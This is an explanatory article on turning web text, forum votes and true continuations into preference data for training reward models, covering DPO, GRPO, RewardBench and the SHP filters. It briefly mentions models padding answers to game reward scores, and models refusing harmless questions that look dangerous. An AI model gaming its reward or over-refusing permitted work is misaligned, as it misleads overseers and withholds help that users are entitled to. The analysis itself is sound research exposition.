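# Turning next-token prediction data into preference signals for alignment and reasoning

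## What next-token data contains and what preference training needs

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, they train a neural network on a corpus, a very large collection of mostly unlabelled text, to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Later stages, together called post-training, turn this text predictor into a system that answers questions, declines dangerous requests and works through mathematics problems step by step. Much of post-training relies on comparisons, in which a person, a program or another model indicates which of several outputs is better. Careful human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect, but text is plentiful, so several groups of researchers have tried to derive comparisons from the text itself.

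### What the next-token loss measures

Pretraining minimises one quantity. For a passage of T tokens x₁, …, x_T it is

next-token loss = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A token to which the model gave probability 0.25 adds 1.39 to the sum, and at probability 0.5 it would add only 0.69. Every token counts in the same way, whether the sentence around it is true, false, elegant or spam.

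The loss therefore measures fit to what people wrote, which differs from what people want a model to write. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Direct Preference Optimization* with a misconception that half the population holds. A model should know about the misconception but not assert it in half of its answers about it. Similarly, a coding assistant should recognise common programming mistakes but write like the rare good programmer in its training data.

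The gap is visible in a base model, which is a pretrained model that has had no further training. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It answers George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and the remark that 2009 was a common year starting on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, which has had full post-training, answers the same prompt in two sentences. Both models can supply the fact, but the base model has no tendency to stop after giving it. Lambert says they differ because next-token training adjusts a model token by token towards one particular text, whereas preference training compares whole responses and also shows the model which ones to avoid.

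### Reward models and the losses of preference training

The basic unit of preference data is the preference pair, a prompt x with two responses, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people mark the responses. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides the simplest version into four steps. First, annotators rank outputs. Second, the developer aggregates the rankings where several annotators saw the same output. Third, the developer trains a reward model on the rankings. Fourth, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model, called the policy, so that its outputs score higher.

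A reward model gives a prompt and response a single score, r. Developers usually build one from an existing language model by adding a layer that produces one number. To train it they use the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, which dates from 1952 and puts the probability that one response beats another at σ(difference in scores), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is

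Bradley–Terry loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

If the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, σ(1.5) is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.70. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to both does not change it, and a score of 2.0 on one prompt need not mean the same as 2.0 on another.

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which samples N answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. If four answers score 0.3, 1.9, −0.4 and 1.1, the user gets the one that scored 1.9. Best-of-N leaves the policy unchanged, whereas reinforcement learning updates it by sampling outputs (rollouts), scoring them and making the high-scoring ones more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model.

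Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Their derivation begins with the policy π that would maximise reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for divergence from a frozen reference model π_ref. That policy has a known form, π_ref multiplied by exp(r/β) and normalised. Solving for the reward gives r = β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone, and because the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences, the extra term cancels. What remains is

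DPO loss = −log σ( β log[π(chosen | x)/π_ref(chosen | x)] − β log[π(rejected | x)/π_ref(rejected | x)] )

Before training, the policy and the reference assign the same probabilities to each response, and the loss is 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.626. The method needs little besides pairs, so anyone who finds an easy source of them can use them immediately.

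Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for a mathematics model, works from scores instead of pairs. For one prompt the policy produces a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁, …, r_G, and each rollout gets a group-relative advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. If one rollout in four earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the successful rollout gets 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely.

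The rewards may come from a reward model or from a check against a known answer. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the usual form of such a verifiable reward: 1 if the output is equivalent to the reference answer, 0 otherwise. For code, the check is often a set of unit tests. A group in which every rollout succeeds, or every one fails, has no spread in its rewards and contributes nothing to learning. Nearly unanimous groups count heavily. A lone success among eight rollouts has an advantage of 2.65, compared with 1 for each success when half of them succeed. Lambert treats this effect of the standard deviation as a bias of the method. A larger limitation is that some tasks, such as writing a letter of condolence, have no answer key. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that simple rules often cannot capture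 complex human preferences.

### One continuation per prefix

Splitting any passage in a corpus gives a prefix and its true continuation. The corpus contains no alternative continuation, no judgment of which is better, and no reward. This is the central difficulty, because the Bradley–Terry and DPO losses need two responses to the same prompt, and GRPO needs a reward for each of several rollouts. Training on preferences from such text therefore requires adding the missing comparison, and there are four ways to do it.

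Practitioners can collect existing comparisons from sites where readers vote on answers or the person who asked accepts one. These votes and acceptances record real human choices between responses to the same question. However, they are available only where a site kept the record, and a vote may reward a joke or an early reply as much as a good answer.

For text without votes, a practitioner can treat the true continuation as the preferred response and pair it with a rejected one, either taken from elsewhere in the corpus or written by a language model. *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the first method, training reward models to score a prefix's own continuation above those of other prefixes. Both methods assume that the original text is better than its replacement. That assumption is fairly safe when the replacement comes from an unrelated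 passage, but doubtful when a strong model has written an alternative to a careless forum post.

A practitioner can also do without a loser by rewarding the policy for how well its own prediction fits the true continuation. The policy reasons about the prefix and then predicts what comes next, and the other rollouts in the group provide the comparison. The practitioner is assuming that better prediction requires better reasoning, which is plausible for the next line of a proof but much less so for boilerplate such as a cookie notice.

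Finally, the practitioner can use a judge, a language model that scores or compares outputs. A judge can assess any text on any criterion that can be put into words, but its errors carry over into the labels. Fan and colleagues list faults documented in earlier studies, including a bias towards responses in a particular position, inconsistent rankings and sensitivity to the wording of the prompt.

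### What makes a signal valuable

A correctly labeled preference pair can still be of little use for training. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied a common way of making pairs, which is to sample several answers from the policy, score them with a reward model, and run DPO with the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected. In their experiments with Llama and Mistral models, going from 5 samples per prompt to 200 brought no steady improvement and often made the trained model worse, even though more samples should give a better chosen answer and a worse rejected one.

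They then drew the pairs from other points in the distribution of 200 scores. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they measured the result on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following test that reports how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer, corrected for length. Training on the best and worst answers gave 43.1%. Pairing an answer two standard deviations above the mean with one two standard deviations below gave 48.2%, while pairing answers two and one standard deviations above the mean gave 34.6%. In all three datasets the chosen answer had the higher reward, so the labels were equally correct by the reward model's standard.

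A high-value signal can therefore be defined as one that improves outputs on tasks not used to build it, whether it is used to select outputs or to train a policy. Testing on such tasks is important for signals from raw text. Even if a reward model can tell true continuations from mismatched ones on new web pages, it remains open whether it can also pick the better answer to a user's question.

Because full training runs are expensive, researchers usually test a reward model on a benchmark first. The standard one is *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024). Its core has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response: 358 for ordinary chat, 456 for harder chat with trick questions, 740 for safety and 1,431 for mathematics and code. The reward model scores the two responses separately and is correct if it scores the chosen one higher, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.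 Many pairs differ in a way that anyone can verify, such as a working function and the same function with a bug. On older preference test sets, accuracy was limited to 60 to 70% because the annotators disagreed with each other. RewardBench includes some of these sets too, at half weight.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder than the first version, and reward models score about 20 points lower on it. Its 1,865 prompts cover six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (whether an answer stays on the question) and ties. Outside the ties domain, each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25%. Ties are questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. For these, the reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, by a margin larger than the spread among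 the right ones. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased queries from real users.

These scores predict rather well how useful a reward model will be for best-of-N selection, but they are a much weaker guide to choosing one for training. Malik and colleagues ran 113 reward models over 16 answers per prompt and found a correlation of 0.87 between the RewardBench 2 average and the average result on the downstream tasks. They also used 17 reward models in proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning algorithm. Models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality, and some high scorers did badly because they came from a different base model than the policy. Liu and colleagues likewise found that a rise from about 80 to above 90 on the first RewardBench did not reliably bring gains on other benchmarks.

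### Cost, scale and the limits of labels

The usual argument for taking preferences from text is that labels are expensive. Fan and colleagues estimated the cost of using GPT-4o to produce as much data as ten public preference datasets contain, about 849,000 pairs in total. They chose GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, as a consistent reference price. They estimated that writing two responses per prompt would cost about $3,700 and that having a single judge label each pair would cost another $1,979. The first figure seems too low, because their token counts give about $4,625 at their stated prices of $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The estimate also leaves out the cost of collecting prompts, repeated judging and staff time.

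Even with the correction, these are small sums. The published totals work out at about two-thirds of a cent per pair, and no laboratory would adopt a noisier training signal to save a few thousand dollars. Human labels are another story:

| Source | Human label | Model label |
|---|---|---|
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) | $0.67 | $0.06 |
| Lambert, as of 2026 | about $1 or more | under $0.01 |
| *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) | $1.30 | – |

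Having people label the same 849,000 pairs at $1.30 each would cost about $1.1 million. But the saving comes from replacing people with a model, which a developer can do without using raw text. Doing so doesn't necessarily lower quality much. *Human or Synthetic?* found that, with equal budgets, synthetic preference data led at first, but human data caught up on helpfulness while a gap remained on summarization.

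The better arguments concern scale, coverage and the quality of labels. Liu and colleagues' collection was the largest curated one they knew of, with 40 million pairs, of which they used 26 million. A single corpus of mathematical web pages with 40 billion tokens would also yield about 26 million prefixes with continuations if cut into pieces of 1,536 tokens, the length that Fan and colleagues used, although each would be a far cruder comparison than a curated pair. Text also covers subjects for which nobody has commissioned prompts, which matters because open preference data is narrower than its volume suggests. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on the first RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data.

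Lambert describes human preference data as noisy but with little bias, and synthetic data as less noisy but more biased. Collecting more labels from the same judge averages out the noise but not the bias. Raw text is at least partly independent of any current judge, though it has its own biases, which preferences derived from it can inherit.

Next-token data cannot replace everything that annotators do. Coyne says annotators may extend the designers' own judgments to new cases, provide evidence about some fact or about what a community believes, or decide with authority as representatives of the public. People who write web pages never saw an alternative continuation and did not agree to represent anybody. Preferences drawn from their text can be evidence of what people write and perhaps of what they value. Developers still have to ask someone if they need to know whether an answer follows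 company policy, or if they want the public to help decide what a model should and should not do.

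## Collecting choices that people have already recorded on the web

A question-and-answer thread holds several responses to one prompt, and its votes and accepted answers record which ones people preferred. Wikipedia's page histories also record choices. When an editor undoes a change, the history keeps both the rejected version and the restored one.

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic turned choices recorded on the web into training data and called the method preference model pretraining. A reward model first trains on millions of these easily collected pairs, then on the few thousand good pairs for the task at hand.

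They used three sources and labelled each in its own way. For Stack Exchange, a network of sites for questions about programming, mathematics and more than 170 other subjects, they gave each answer

score = round(log₂(1 + upvotes)), plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

and −1 if its votes were negative overall. They then drew two answers to the same question with different scores, which gave 5.8 million training pairs. Because of the logarithm, going from 1 upvote to 3 counts for as much as going from 31 to 63. Acceptance is worth about as much as a doubling of the votes.

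Each Reddit pair consists of two chains of comments under one post that are identical except for the last comment, and the chain whose last comment had more upvotes is marked as better (1.1 million pairs). The Wikipedia pairs come from edits whose authors noted that they were reverting "suspected vandalism". The restored text is the chosen response and the vandalised text is the rejected one, and each pair covers only the section that changed (1.4 million pairs). The Wikipedia labels are probably right more often than Reddit votes are, although some of the suspected vandals may have been sincere. However, the Wikipedia pairs are also easy to tell apart, and learning to spot an obscenity in an article teaches a reward model little about choosing between two competent answers.

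### From a thread to preference pairs

The choice of site matters a good deal. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained the same model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, on 800,000 pairs from each of three sites. It scored 69.0 on RewardBench after training on Quora, 77.0 after Reddit and 84.4 after Stack Exchange. The researchers credit Stack Exchange's stricter quality control, which is plausible, though they did not test this separately. The subject mattered much less, since training on pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics site alone gave 83.3.

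Researchers at Stanford made the same choice when they built the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), which has 385,563 pairs from Reddit. They picked 18 subreddits (topic forums) with at least 100,000 subscribers each, where people post questions and voters value helpful replies. These include forums for cooking, legal advice and engineering. Moderators of the history forum expect citations, but most comments in the dataset have none, so the preferred comment may not be the more accurate one. Reddit users are also disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries, so their votes don't represent people in general.

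Next, the practitioner groups replies by question, because vote totals are comparable only within a thread. A Reddit score is 1 plus upvotes minus downvotes. The Stanford group kept posts scoring at least 10 and comments scoring at least 2, and dropped edited posts and any comment by a moderator or the person who had asked the question. Skipping very new threads is also sensible, because their vote totals are still changing.

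Then the practitioner needs a rule for the winner. Wang and colleagues took the answer with the higher net vote and counted acceptance as one extra upvote. The trouble with any such rule is that early replies collect more votes because more people see them. SHP therefore includes a pair only if the later comment outscored the earlier one. (One line of the dataset's description gives this rule the wrong way round, but the explanation beside it and the data fields agree that the winner is the later comment.)

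A practitioner can also require a minimum gap between the two scores, but the evidence for doing so is weak. The Stanford group trained a model on cooking questions using only pairs in which the winner had at least twice the loser's score, with at most five pairs per post. The model predicted held-out votes more accurately, except where the score ratio was above about 3.5. Because the group introduced the minimum ratio and the cap on pairs together, the cap may explain the improvement. Wang and colleagues sorted Stack Exchange pairs by gap and trained a model on each group. The model trained on gaps of one or two votes averaged 70.3 over five benchmarks, and the model trained on gaps of eleven or more averaged 70.7. The model trained on the close pairs did worse on RewardBench (79.9 against 85.2) but better on RM-Bench, another test of reward models (75.2 against 71.1).

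The cap is easier to justify, because fifty comments under one post can form 1,225 pairs. Without it, a few popular threads could dominate the data, and the model can easily memorise a comment that appears in dozens of pairs. Finally, the practitioner removes duplicate replies and assigns whole threads to the training set or the test set, so no comment appears in both.

Suppose a home baker asks why her sourdough loaf collapses when she cuts the top before baking, and gets seven replies:

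| Reply | Posted | Tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joke about the loaf losing the will to live | 09:00 | 15 | 40 |
| Short diagnosis: the dough rose for too long | 09:10 | 60 | 12 |
| How to judge the rise by poking the dough (accepted) | 10:30 | 170 | 30 |
| Advice to chill the dough first | 12:00 | 150 | 18 |
| Copy of the short diagnosis | 14:00 | 60 | 5 |
| "Same problem here" | 15:00 | 5 | 1 |
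| Advice to cut with a wet blade | next day | 65 | 26 |

"Same problem here" is removed because it has no upvotes, and the copy is removed too. The remaining five replies make ten pairs, and the joke wins all four of its pairs on raw votes. Counting acceptance as one extra vote does not change that, since it raises the poking advice only to 31. Under the Stack Exchange formula of Askell and colleagues, assuming no downvotes, the joke scores 5 and the poking advice scores 6, including 1 for acceptance, so the useful answer wins.

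The timing rule removes all four of the joke's wins, because the joke came first. It also removes two reasonable pairs, in which the poking advice beat the chilling and wet-blade advice that came after it. That leaves four pairs. If the winner must have at least double the loser's score, only two remain: the poking advice over the short diagnosis (30 to 12) and the wet blade over the short diagnosis (26 to 12). A cap of five pairs per thread changes nothing here. If the two replies must also be similar in length, the first pair is removed, because the poking advice has 170 tokens and the short diagnosis has 60. That leaves one pair.

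The surviving pair probably marks the correct explanation as the loser. The baker accepted the poking advice, which agrees with the short diagnosis that the dough had risen for too long. The filters all worked as intended, but none of them checked whether an explanation was correct.

### What the timing rule and length matching leave

The timing rule addresses exposure, since a comment that starts hours late and still finishes ahead has had less time to collect votes, and its lead is hard to explain by visibility alone. The rule does not address herding, the tendency of voters to follow the score they already see. In *Is sorting method considered during data collection?*, a Hugging Face discussion of SHP, one of the dataset's creators puts this effect as high as 25 to 32%, citing a study by Muchnik and colleagues. The late comment must have overcome herding to get ahead, but once ahead, it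 benefits from herding too. The direction of the preference is therefore more trustworthy than its size, which is another reason not to rely on large score gaps.

The rule has its own drawback, because the winner in every SHP pair was posted later than the loser (or at the same moment), and someone who writes later can read the earlier replies, correct them and add to them. A reward model may learn to favor phrases such as "as others have said".

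Length is a larger problem. In a subset of 93,301 SHP pairs, Fan and colleagues found that preferred comments averaged 173.6 tokens and rejected ones 88.8. This is the largest proportional gap among the ten datasets in their table. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of human judgments on chatbot replies, the averages are 82.2 and 73.6. The SHP pairs had already passed the timing rule, so that rule evidently does not remove the advantage of long comments.

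Longer replies deserve some of their advantage, since a person who writes three paragraphs about a tax question has usually put in more effort than one who writes a line. But a reward model cannot easily distinguish effort from length, so a policy trained against it can raise its score more easily by padding answers than by improving them. Length matching addresses this by keeping only pairs of replies with similar lengths, or by keeping equal numbers of pairs in which the longer and the shorter reply won. In the balanced version, always picking the longer reply is no more accurate than guessing. Strict matching throws away many pairs, including those in which the longer reply won because it was more complete. Neither version controls for formatting, confident tone or jokes.

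Humour is the hardest of these to filter, because a joke can be any length and can be posted at any time. The main defence is the choice of forum, and the SHP list consists largely of forums where people want an answer. Askell and colleagues also used only Reddit forums that they judged to be of high quality, but they included Showerthoughts and tifu, where people post amusing observations and accounts of their own blunders, and where votes presumably reward entertaining posts.

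### How much labelled data the pairs save

Askell and colleagues tested preference model pretraining on seven smaller datasets: human comparisons of summaries, a multiple-choice test of common sense called HellaSwag, and five sets of ethical judgments. With only 500 pairs for fine-tuning, models above roughly a billion parameters were considerably more accurate if they had first trained on the web pairs. Smaller models did not appear to benefit. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still gained, but less. They report accuracy at each amount of data but do not give a single figure for the labels saved. Most of the benefit came with fewer than about 10,000 pairs, and a developer paying for human labels is likely to be in that range.

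Training with the preference loss alone transferred poorly, and with enough fine-tuning data the model ended up worse than one that had skipped the stage. Adding the ordinary next-token loss on the better response fixed this. The researchers suspect that the preference loss alone teaches "trivial" features, such as length and the frequency of certain tokens.

They also found that the ranking in the votes was less useful than a cruder label. For each pair in which A beat B, they made two new pairs by putting a word in front of the text:

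GOOD: A beats BAD: A

BAD: B beats GOOD: B

The model now judges whether a label fits a single text, instead of comparing two texts directly. Average accuracy was 5 points higher after this change with 500 fine-tuning pairs, and 2 points higher with 5,000. The proposed explanation is that a model trained on rankings learns a detailed ranking of quality from Reddit or Stack Exchange, which it must then unlearn when the new task ranks things differently.

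They checked this on an artificial task, training a model to learn an arbitrary ranking of symbols. Pretraining on a slightly scrambled version of the ranking helped, but it helped less as the scrambling increased, and eventually it was worse than no pretraining. Labelling the top half of the symbols good and the bottom half bad worked about as well as a moderately scrambled ranking. So a coarse label is safer when forum users' preferences may differ a lot from those the task requires, and a ranking is better when the two nearly agree.

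People had written both responses in all of these pairs. In a side experiment, Askell and colleagues replaced the worse Reddit comment with one from a language model. Transfer improved clearly on HellaSwag and somewhat on summaries, but both contain model-written text. Results on the ethics datasets were mixed.

### Which abilities improve with more votes

Askell and colleagues showed that training on forum pairs prepares a model well for other data. Wang and colleagues examined a question that work had left open, how far a reward model improves with more forum pairs. They used about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. They trained without the GOOD and BAD labels or the next-token loss, and tracked the Bradley–Terry loss on test sets unrelated to Stack Exchange.

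| Kind of test | What the reward model must do | Effect of more forum pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Reject a fluent response that is off the topic, incomplete or contains a planted error | Loss fell steadily at all three sizes |
| Objective | Prefer the correct answer in code, mathematics, science or instruction following | No improvement at 1.5B; weak and partial at 7B; consistent at 72B |
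| Subjective | Agree with the preferences of users, trained annotators or GPT-4 | No steady improvement at any size |

With more training, the 7B model improved slightly on one set of programming problems and on instruction following, but got worse on another set of programming problems and on graduate-level science questions. Stack Exchange votes seem to contain information about correctness, but a small model extracts little of it.

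The subjective tests come closest to what people want from a chatbot, so the lack of progress on them needs explaining. Wang and colleagues attribute it to style, and they have some evidence. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of held-out pairs in which the longer answer had won, but on only 57% of those in which the shorter one had. As training went on, the first figure stayed roughly level while the second rose in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. The model began with the shortcut that Askell and colleagues had suspected and gradually learned something better. A developer with a hundred thousand pairs has too little data for that to happen, and so has more reason to pair answers of similar length.

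If the subjective judges themselves like long answers, a reward model that stops favouring length will appear to get worse. To allow for this, Wang and colleagues replaced the difference in reward, D, with

R = αD + βZ

where Z holds the differences between the two responses in length and in the number of lists, headings and bold passages, and α and β are weights fitted to the test labels. If β absorbs the judges' taste for length, what remains should reflect content. With this correction the 72B model did better than the 7B model, except on GPT-4's labels. More training data still did not help, however, and Wang and colleagues leave that as an open question.

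Results are more favourable when the reward models are used to select outputs. The 72B reward model picked the best of 256 answers from a 7B chat model, and a language model then graded its choices. Whether extra votes help depends partly on the judge. On the benchmark Arena-Hard, whose judge is instructed to value concise answers, results improved until about 10 million training pairs. On AlpacaEval, whose judge is asked only to pick the better output, they peaked at 0.6 million.

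Forum pretraining again helped more when fine-tuning used fewer human comparisons. With about 7,000 comparisons, it raised the 7B model's accuracy on RewardBench's mathematics and code pairs from 88.0% to 96.4%. With about 800,000, accuracy rose only from 95.9% to 96.8%, and several of the 72B model's scores fell slightly. Forum votes are mainly a substitute for labels that a developer lacks, but they can also help a large laboratory. When Wang and colleagues used the 72B reward model for reinforcement learning with GRPO, forum pretraining raised the trained policy's score from 56.6 to 64.5 on coding and from 73.5 to 78.1 on creative writing. Mathematics improved by 2.3 points and open questions by 1.1. These benchmarks are private to the company, so outsiders cannot check them.

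Safety did not follow the same pattern. With more training, the larger models responded more cautiously to harmless questions that look dangerous, such as questions about weapons in a video game. SHP would not fix this, because it leaves out the toxic material a model would need to learn what to refuse, and its creators advise against using it for that purpose.

### Noise, and the supply of usable threads

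Forum votes contain many choices that a good reward model would reverse. Wang and colleagues used an existing 72B reward model to remove every pair in which it scored the lower-voted answer higher. This filter raised the RewardBench score from 69.0 to 85.4 with the Quora data, but only from 84.4 to 84.9 with Stack Exchange.

They then trained models on the discarded pairs alone. The one trained on pairs where the existing reward model had disagreed most strongly with the voters scored 15.8% on RewardBench, far below chance. Wang and colleagues argue that the discarded votes are real human preferences and that filtering only imposes the reward model's preferences. They are partly right, since a model trained on pairs selected for disagreement with a reward model will also disagree with it. But preferring RewardBench's broken programs to its working ones is hard to defend as a matter of taste.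 Filtering is worthwhile for Quora but unlikely to help much for Stack Exchange.

The remaining constraint is the amount of data. Most Stack Exchange questions have a single reply, and many replies have no votes, so most of the site yields no pairs. Wang and colleagues collected as much of this kind of data as they could and got about 30 billion tokens, whereas language models pretrain on trillions. Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, the successor to SHP, combines Reddit with Stack Exchange and still has only one to ten million examples. More forums would add pairs, but not necessarily the kind a developer needs. For reasoning, *CodePMP* reports that pairs of model-written programs worked better than forum pairs.

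## Treating the true continuation as the preferred answer

Most web pages have no competing answers or votes, but Fan and colleagues can still make preference pairs from them by using pieces of other passages as the rejected answers. The procedure would run on any text, but they tested it on mathematical web pages because existing benchmarks separate mathematics from safety and general chat, which makes it easier to see what carries over between them.

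### From web pages to comparisons

The text comes from FineMath-4plus and InfiwebMath-4plus, two selections of the better mathematical pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Each run uses one of them and follows five steps:

1. Join the pages end to end into one long stream of tokens.
2. Cut the stream into chunks of 1,536 tokens, wherever the cuts happen to fall.
3. Split each chunk into a prefix of 512 tokens and a continuation of 1,024.
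4. Take a batch of B chunks and score every prefix with every continuation, which gives a B × B table of scores.
5. In each row, treat the score of the prefix's own continuation as chosen and the other B − 1 as rejected, then compute the loss and update the reward model.

The rejected responses are in-batch negatives, so nobody has to find or write them. If s(pᵢ, rⱼ) is the score of continuation j after prefix i, the loss for the batch is

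Bradley–Terry loss = (1/B) Σᵢ (1/(B − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} −log σ( s(pᵢ, rᵢ) − s(pᵢ, rⱼ) )

To this Fan and colleagues add a score-centering penalty, multiplied by 0.01:

centering penalty = (1/B) Σᵢ [ s(pᵢ, rᵢ)² + (1/(B − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} s(pᵢ, rⱼ)² ]

Suppose a batch has three chunks, and in one row the prefix's own continuation scores 2.0 while the other two score 0.5 and 1.0. The differences are 1.5 and 1.0, which give losses of 0.201 and 0.313 and a mean of 0.257. The penalty for the row is 4 + (0.25 + 1)/2 = 4.625, which adds 0.046 to the loss. If all three scores fell by 1, the Bradley–Terry loss would stay at 0.257, but the penalty would add only 0.011. The penalty constrains the overall level of the scores, which the Bradley–Terry loss does not. It also discourages very large gaps, which Fan and colleagues consider risky when the labels are this noisy.

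Every run uses 11 million tokens, or about 7,160 chunks, which is consistent with the roughly 7,000 rows in each of the two datasets on Hugging Face's *reward-scaling* page. At a batch size of 32, each prefix takes part in 31 comparisons, for a total of roughly 222,000. These comparisons are far from independent because they reuse the same 7,160 passages. Pairing every prefix with every continuation in its batch also sends about 350 million tokens through the model, far more than the 11 million in the dataset. For their largest reward model, built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Fan and colleagues cut the batch size to 8, which leaves about 50,000 comparisons.

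The chosen text is often nothing like an answer. One FineMath page reproduced in the paper starts with a problem about finding the height of a room with a floor of 24 by 48 feet and a space diagonal of 56 feet. The answer, 16 feet, appears almost immediately, followed by a request to report mistakes and a list of more problems about cuboids. If a chunk began at the top of this page, the prefix would already contain the answer, and the "preferred response" would be the remaining cuboid problems and the start of the next page in the stream.

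### What the score measures

This training teaches a reward model to judge how well a continuation fits its prefix, and the model gains nothing from recognising good writing in general. In a batch of 32, each continuation is the chosen response in 31 comparisons and a rejected response in 31 others. A bonus for clear prose, regardless of the prefix, would help in the first 31 and hurt in the other 31. At the start of training, when all the scores are close together, the two effects cancel exactly.

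A short derivation makes this precise. Take a prefix p and two continuations, a and b. One of them really followed p, and the other is a negative drawn from some distribution q. Let P(r | p) be the probability, in the corpus, that r follows p. The chance that a is the true continuation and b the negative is proportional to P(a | p) q(b), and the chance of the reverse is proportional to P(b | p) q(a). The odds in favour of a are therefore

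P(a | p) q(b) / [ P(b | p) q(a) ]

The Bradley–Terry model puts the same odds at exp(s(p, a) − s(p, b)). Its expected loss is lowest when the two agree, and they agree for every pair of continuations if

s(p, r) = log [ P(r | p) / q(r) ] + C(p)

where C(p) is any constant that depends on the prefix alone. With negatives drawn at random from the corpus, q(r) is simply how common r is overall. A continuation that follows this prefix once in a thousand times, but turns up once in a million times in general, scores log 1,000, or 6.9. A closing line such as "Thanks for reading" scores 0 if it is as common here as anywhere else.

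Statisticians call this quantity pointwise mutual information. By Bayes' rule it also equals log [ P(p | r) / P(p) ], so a continuation scores higher when the prefix is easier to guess from it. The score doesn't directly measure whether the continuation is true, useful or kind.

In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, a follow-up on images, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove a matching result for a closely related loss. They describe the score learned from independent negatives as a measure of topic association, which can rank an accurate and an inaccurate answer on the same topic equally. In experiments that support this, they froze a vision-language model and trained only a small scoring layer on its internal states. When the rejected captions came from other images, the layer reached 99% accuracy in training but did worse than the untrained model on a benchmark of preference pairs.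 It improved on the benchmark when the rejected captions were copies of the true caption with one detail changed, such as a blue fence instead of a red one.

Negatives from other passages probably helped Fan and colleagues because their passages all come from mathematical pages and share much of their vocabulary and format. Topic alone separates such passages less easily than it separates a caption about horses from one about a kitchen. If some negatives come from the same page as the prefix, q describes text from that page, so the topic largely cancels and the score must depend on what belongs at this particular point. The choice of negatives therefore determines what the reward model measures. Li, Fan and colleagues trained two scoring layers on different parts of their edited captions. The layers were nearly level on one benchmark (59.7% and 60.3%) but reached 72.0% and 78.4% in judging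 which answers described things that were not in the image.

The formula is an idealisation that assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent any score. Fan and colleagues had 7,160 chunks and used a penalty that pulls scores towards zero. A reward model trained so briefly must still rely heavily on what its base model already represents. Training pushes its scores towards the formula's values, but they may remain far from them.

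All the continuations have 1,024 tokens, so the training doesn't favour long ones. This is an advantage over forum votes, where preferred comments can be twice as long as rejected ones. But the reward model also never trains on comparisons between, say, a 60-token reply and a 600-token one, so it can keep any length preference it started with. Li, Fan and colleagues ran into this problem even though two-thirds of their pairs matched exactly in length. On a benchmark category where length largely decides the result, their 2-billion-parameter model scored 99.8% and their 8-billion-parameter model scored 18.7%.

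### When the prefix contains an error or a harmful request

Suppose a home-improvement page gives the floor area of a 7-by-8-foot room as 54 square feet, then begins to price a carpet at $3 per square foot. One continuation uses 54 and gets $162. The other corrects the area to 56 and gets $168. If nine in ten pages with this mistake continue with 54, and the two continuations are equally common elsewhere, the ideal score is higher for the wrong continuation by log 9, or about 2.2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the wrong continuation is then preferred with probability 0.9.

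The problem gets worse if the right answer is well known. If the correct calculation is three times as common elsewhere as the mistaken one, dividing by q widens the gap to log 27, or about 3.3. The score penalises the correct text for appearing in many other places, while the mistaken text is specific to pages with this mistake.

Most mathematical pages contain no mistakes, so the likely next step is also the correct one. A wrong step fits the preceding text poorly, so a reward model that learns to judge fit can also learn something about correctness. This is probably why mathematical text helps with mathematical benchmarks. Fit and correctness differ when the prompt contains a false premise that a good assistant should correct.

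The ideal score can also rank a harmful answer above an equally likely refusal. If a forum post asks how to secretly read a partner's private messages, detailed instructions and a general refusal might each follow one such post in a hundred. The instructions appear almost nowhere else, perhaps in one continuation in a million overall, but the refusal would suit many other requests and appears in one in 10,000. The ideal score is then 9.2 for the instructions and 4.6 for the refusal. A refusal that discussed the partner's privacy would score higher than the general one because it would be more specific to the request.

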